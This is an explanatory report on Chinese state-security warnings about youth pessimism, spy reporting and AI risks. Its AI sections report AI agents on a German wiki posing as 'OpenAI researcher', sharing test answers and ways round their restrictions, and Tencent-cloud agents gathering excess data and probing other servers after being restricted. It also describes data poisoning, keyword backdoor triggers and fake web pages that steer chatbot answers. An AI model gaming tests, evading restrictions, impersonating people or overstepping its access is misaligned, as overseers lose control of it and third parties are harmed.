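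The posts better support the narrower claim that in 2023 the ministry objected to what people were saying about China's economy, while in 2026 it objected to how young people felt about their own lives. In 2026 it ended by urging them to work hard, whereas earlier it had threatened to punish crimes.

This was new for the ministry but not for the Chinese government. Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, points out in *評中國青年「躺平的國安化」* (2026) that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had already run clean-up campaigns against excessive pessimism and the idea that effort is useless. The ministry added the claim that foreigners were paying to spread such ideas. Hung argues that this turns a domestic problem into an external one, so that officials can avoid dealing with housing costs and blocked careers. Chinese leaders also blamed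 Western influence for corrupting the young during a campaign against "spiritual pollution" in 1983 and 1984.

### Whether mass warnings help to catch spies

Guo Min, a former deputy head of a Chinese police station, told Radio Free Asia that the campaign was "not real counter-espionage". He said that people with access to secrets already receive security training, as he did, and that catching spies does not usually require the public's help. He thinks the ministry is really getting people to watch one another.

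Greitens told Gan that when governments encourage people to report threats, people tend to report too much. This matters because spies are rare. If, for example, one stranger in 100,000 is a spy, and citizens report every spy but also one innocent stranger in 1,000, officers would receive about 100 false reports for each true one. In 2023 a young woman called the hotline about her boyfriend because he could not remember the words and tune of the national anthem. Other users had urged her on, and nothing links her call to a particular post.

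The ministry has argued since its first post that spies hide too well for specialists alone to find. In January 2024 it released a video of cases in which citizens had reported threats (Global Times, *China releases news video on building people's defense line for national security*, 2024). In June 2025 it said that public cooperation had helped destroy the CIA's network in China, according to China Daily. But the best-known loss of CIA informants came shortly before Xi took office, and the hotline opened only in 2015.

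The ministry's cases are a better answer to Guo. The student in Tibet and the unemployed man at the border had no secrets to sell and no reason to have received security training. They were useful to a spy because they could stand near a military site with a phone. If foreign agencies recruit such people online and approach hundreds of them, a warning that reaches everyone makes sense. In June 2026 the ministry gave similar advice about strangers who pay people to take photographs or measurements at military and technology exhibitions (Global Times, *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography*, 2026). Foreign agencies certainly advertise to the Chinese public. Purbrick notes that in May 2025 the CIA released two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese citizens.

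The ministry chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check most of them. Success stories also leave out innocent people who were reported. Judging the campaign would require the number of tips received each year before and after August 2023, and the share that led officers to a spy, because a rise in tips alone could mean more vigilance or more false alarms.

The articles on the economy and "lying flat" are much harder to defend as public education. Readers warned that a stranger may pay for photographs of an airfield know what to refuse and what to report, but those told that foreigners want young people to feel discouraged can do little except suspect anyone who sounds discouraged. Such articles may also make the practical warnings less believable. Shijie Wang found that some commentators who had blamed foreign forces for earlier protests openly rejected the ministry's account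 of "lying flat".

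## How artificial intelligence became a recurring warning

Like its other posts, the ministry's warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) mix practical advice with political claims. In August 2025 it warned about false material in the data that companies use to train AI systems. In September 2026 Chen published a long article on AI under his own name. Four days later the ministry told its followers about a German website that had been taken over by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using software and websites.

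| Date | Text | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Ministry post on training data | False or biased data makes AI unreliable |
| 24 May 2026 or earlier | Ministry post on careless new employees | Staff upload secrets to AI apps |
| 8 June 2026 | Ministry post on AI relay services | Middlemen copy, sell or send abroad what users type |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen's article in *China Cyberspace* | Six risks, from political rumours to war |
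| 17 September 2026 | Ministry post on OpenAI's agents | Agents act together outside their limits |

Given how often the ministry posts, it has probably issued other AI warnings, including some before August 2025.

### False data in AI systems

A language model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and if enough of that text is false, the model can repeat the falsehoods. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry called contaminated data a fundamental challenge to AI safety. The ministry complained of false information, invented stories and biased viewpoints. The harms it listed were mostly practical, including abnormal swings in financial markets, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses (Vientiane Times, 2025).

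Data poisoning means deliberately tampering with training data. It is narrower than data pollution, which also includes careless or low-quality material that nobody planted. Lan (2025) described data poisoning in the magazine Beijing Review as a new form of cyberattack. People's Daily's *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026) explains two methods. Poisoners can mass-produce fake web pages and news stories for AI companies to collect, or hide a trigger in a model so that a certain keyword brings up a prepared answer.

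Attackers can also use a faster method that does not touch the training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a fake page can affect their answers on the day it appears. *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* (Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao, 2026) describes a case from state television's 15 March consumer programme. A marketing firm published more than ten articles praising a smart wristband it had made up, and within two hours several leading AI models were recommending it. This was easy because nobody else had written about the wristband. An attacker would have more trouble with a subject that thousands of genuine pages cover.

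*你每天用的AI，可能被“投毒”了*, an article reposted on the Chinese portal Sina in July 2026, warned that hostile forces abroad could use such methods to feed chatbots rumours about the party and the government. The article may not have come from the ministry, but the ministry's own complaint about "biased viewpoints" could cover the same concern. When officials decide which views are biased, cleaning up the data can also mean removing criticism.

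### Secrets typed into an AI app

In another post, the ministry described a researcher, "Xiao Li", who uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI app to save time on a report. The ministry said this leaked classified information about the research field and that Li faced serious consequences, according to CCTV.com's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026). Sina's copy, posted on 14 June 2026, dates the notice to "today (24th)", so the original appeared no later than 24 May.

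Most AI apps send whatever the user types to the provider's computers, where staff may be able to read it, hackers may steal it, and the company may use it to train later models. The ministry did not name the app or say whether anyone had seen Li's data. It treated AI as one more way for careless staff to leak secrets, telling the story alongside two others, about an employee who discussed a secret project at a colleague's home and a new official who posted a photograph of a classified document on WeChat. The ministry told readers never to process classified information with AI tools on the internet, and to download AI apps only from proper sources because some are fakes.

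### Relay services for foreign models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, do not officially support users in mainland China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Chinese developers still want these models because they are good at writing code. Many developers therefore use AI relay services, unofficial intermediaries that pass requests to models the developers could not otherwise reach. On 8 June 2026 the ministry published a detailed warning about these services.

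A user pays the relay's operator and receives a key, a string of characters that serves as a password. The user's software sends each request, with the key, to the relay's server, which forwards the request to Claude, GPT or another model and sends back the answer. The ministry explained in *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (2026) that people like relays because they can reach many Chinese and foreign models through one service, often below the official price, and pay by ordinary Chinese methods. They can also get around limits on network access and on sending data abroad.

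The relay's operator can read everything that passes through it, because the server has to decrypt each request before encrypting it again for the AI company. If a programmer pastes in the code of a faulty payment system and asks for help, the operator can keep the code, any passwords in it and the model's answer. The AI company abroad also receives the code. State television returned to the subject on 13 June, with experts who said relay operators hide their identities and keep copies of users' data (IT Home's *国家安全部发布使用“AI中转站”风险提示*, 2026).

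The ministry listed four dangers:

- Some operators store data without proper encryption, or sell it to other AI companies for training.
- Some pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. Users may not notice, because all they see is the answer.
- Some relays contain back doors, through which criminals can plant malicious code on a user's device, steal account keys or take control of the machine.
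- Some operators send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose trade secrets or even state secrets.

All of this is technically feasible, but the ministry did not name any relays or say how many victims there were, so readers could not tell how common these abuses were.

The ministry acknowledged that relays fill a gap in the market and did not tell people to stop using them. It advised users to choose authorised services, remove personal and project details from their requests, change their keys regularly and turn off data sharing they do not need. It said anyone who notices strange charges or an unexplained account ban should stop using the relay, change passwords, scan for viruses and keep the evidence. It also asked readers to call the 12339 hotline if they suspected someone of using a relay to steal state secrets.

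Most of this is sensible advice that a company's own security staff might give. But a developer in mainland China cannot use Claude through an "authorised" service, because Anthropic does not offer one there. Following the advice strictly would mean switching to a model that is officially available in China, though the ministry did not say so.

The ministry used the post to promote a campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to clean up abuses of AI. Three months later, the regulator's journal published Chen's article.

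### Chen's article of September 2026

The journal *China Cyberspace* published the article on 13 September. Caixin reproduced the opening, in which Chen described AI as the main arena of global technological competition. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the title as a call for both a "security barrier" around AI and the technology's "sound and orderly development".

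Chen began with Xi's views on AI, which he arranged under eight headings. He wrote that China must treat AI as a strategic industry and rely on its own strength, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. Only later did he set out six risks, which the financial site JRJ published in Chinese:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes (AI-made audio or video that imitates real people), AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk.
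2. **Cyberattack.** AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of malicious programs, so attackers need less skill and money.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spy agencies use AI to collect and sort data, while some Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products.
4. **Foreign control of technology.** Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
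5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may reinforce prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** AI helps armies analyse intelligence, identify targets and make decisions. Chen cited the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

In the political security section of his article, Chen reported that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than most people could type or read, so automated software probably accounts for much of it. Neither figure measures how often people use AI to attack the party, and Chen gave no example there of a deepfake or a network of automated accounts.

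Chen was more specific about cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in attack and defence. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Stan (2026) reported in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen's article gave no example of an attack.

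Western governments have similar fears. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking allies, warned that advanced AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reported that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but attacks had not yet risen in proportion. AFP's report *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) gives an example involving WeChat, which Chen's ministry uses. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, which could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

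Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find software flaws in bulk, without suggesting that China might be one of them. Days before his article, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for such flaws, and identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. That case does not show that the Chinese state was involved.

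To reduce the risks, Chen called for closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, faster legislation and a platform to monitor AI and give early warning, according to China Daily. He also wanted more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI. This research would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, which addresses his complaint about export controls more directly than his fear of rumours or leaks.

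Chen opposed "technological barriers" between countries and, in Martin's account, called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. He did not ask China to slow down, though the article appeared just as the heads of leading American AI companies were urging a more measured pace. Chen did not mention their appeals, and *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

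### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

On 17 September the ministry wrote that a group of AI agents connected with OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June while carrying out test tasks. According to the ministry's account, which Wang Li (2026) reported for state television in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”国安部披露细节*, the agents left more than 10,000 messages, some under names such as "OpenAI researcher", and used them to share test answers and ways around their restrictions.

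The ministry also criticised the company, which it said had known about the agents' behaviour within weeks but had not promptly published the details or issued a warning. It said a similar incident had then happened on another foreign platform.

The ministry was retelling a story that was already attracting attention, and it did not give a source for its details. It named neither the wiki nor the second platform, and it quoted nobody from OpenAI or the website. Global Times' English version, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), uses "reportedly" for the claims that the agents hijacked the site and that the company noticed within weeks. State television's Chinese version presents both claims as fact.

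The ministry also overstated how agents learn from one another. It wrote that once one agent learned a skill, the others could "upgrade" at the same time. An agent that reads a tip on a web page can use it in its current task, but the tip does not change the underlying model, and agents that never visit the page do not learn from it.

The ministry advised setting strict limits on AI agents, not letting them use accounts and data freely, and stopping them at once if they exceed their permissions. State television's version of the story includes no foreign spy and no request to call the hotline.

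### Whether the ministry fears AI itself

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control, meaning AI systems acting beyond human direction. He did discuss agents in his section on espionage and leaks, where he mentioned open-source tools nicknamed "lobsters" that became popular in early 2026. But he worried that malicious outsiders could use these tools to take remote control of a user's device or obtain the user's data. Bloomberg's reporters concluded that he saw AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

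Much of the article therefore continues the ministry's older message. Its rumour-spreading "hostile forces" resemble the foreigners the ministry had blamed in April for the mood of "lying flat", and its careless users of foreign chatbots resemble the careless employees in the ministry's spy stories. Even in the post about the German wiki, the ministry blamed an American company. It published that post a week before Xi and Donald Trump were due to meet, when both leaders were under pressure to discuss AI. A story about an American company's secrecy may have been useful to Beijing then, although there is no direct evidence that the ministry told it for that reason.

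On the other hand, the ministry described AI systems acting together in ways their operators apparently did not intend, and its advice was about controlling the systems. The agents in that story were not working for a hostile government, and the ministry did not claim that anyone had told them to take over the website. This makes the story hard to explain as a counter-espionage warning applied to a new subject.

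Other Chinese officials shared this concern. On 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance rather than law. Martin reported that it focuses on agents and "embodied" AI, which operates in robots and other machines, and names loss of control as a core risk. On 5 August, the state portal China.com.cn had already published advice on AI that "acts on its own" (*警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做*).

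The analysts who spoke to AFP that month thought the concern was real but different from the American debate about superintelligence. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund, said the cybersecurity effects of AI agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's worries. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said Chinese leaders see AI as more like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. But he added that recent incidents and the speed of progress had made its dangers a higher priority for them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought both governments were reaching a more realistic understanding of the risks, though he said China also feared that others would use "security" as a reason to hold back its technology.

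These comments are about the Chinese government as a whole, and the regulator wrote the framework, so neither proves much about the MSS. The ministry's own texts suggest that it still sees AI mostly as a tool for enemies and a source of leaks, though one post goes further. The two concerns overlap in practice. The ministry warned that AI agents could set up footholds on foreign websites without the usual signs of an attack, and a counter-intelligence service would want to detect such footholds whether a spy or a faulty test had created them.

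A post about a Chinese system that went wrong would be stronger evidence that the ministry worries about the technology itself. Such cases exist. In November, for example, Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao of Nankai University wrote about a group of agents running on Tencent's cloud service whose only task was to find directions for parks. When a mapping service restricted their access, the agents collected more geographical data than they needed and began probing other companies' servers.
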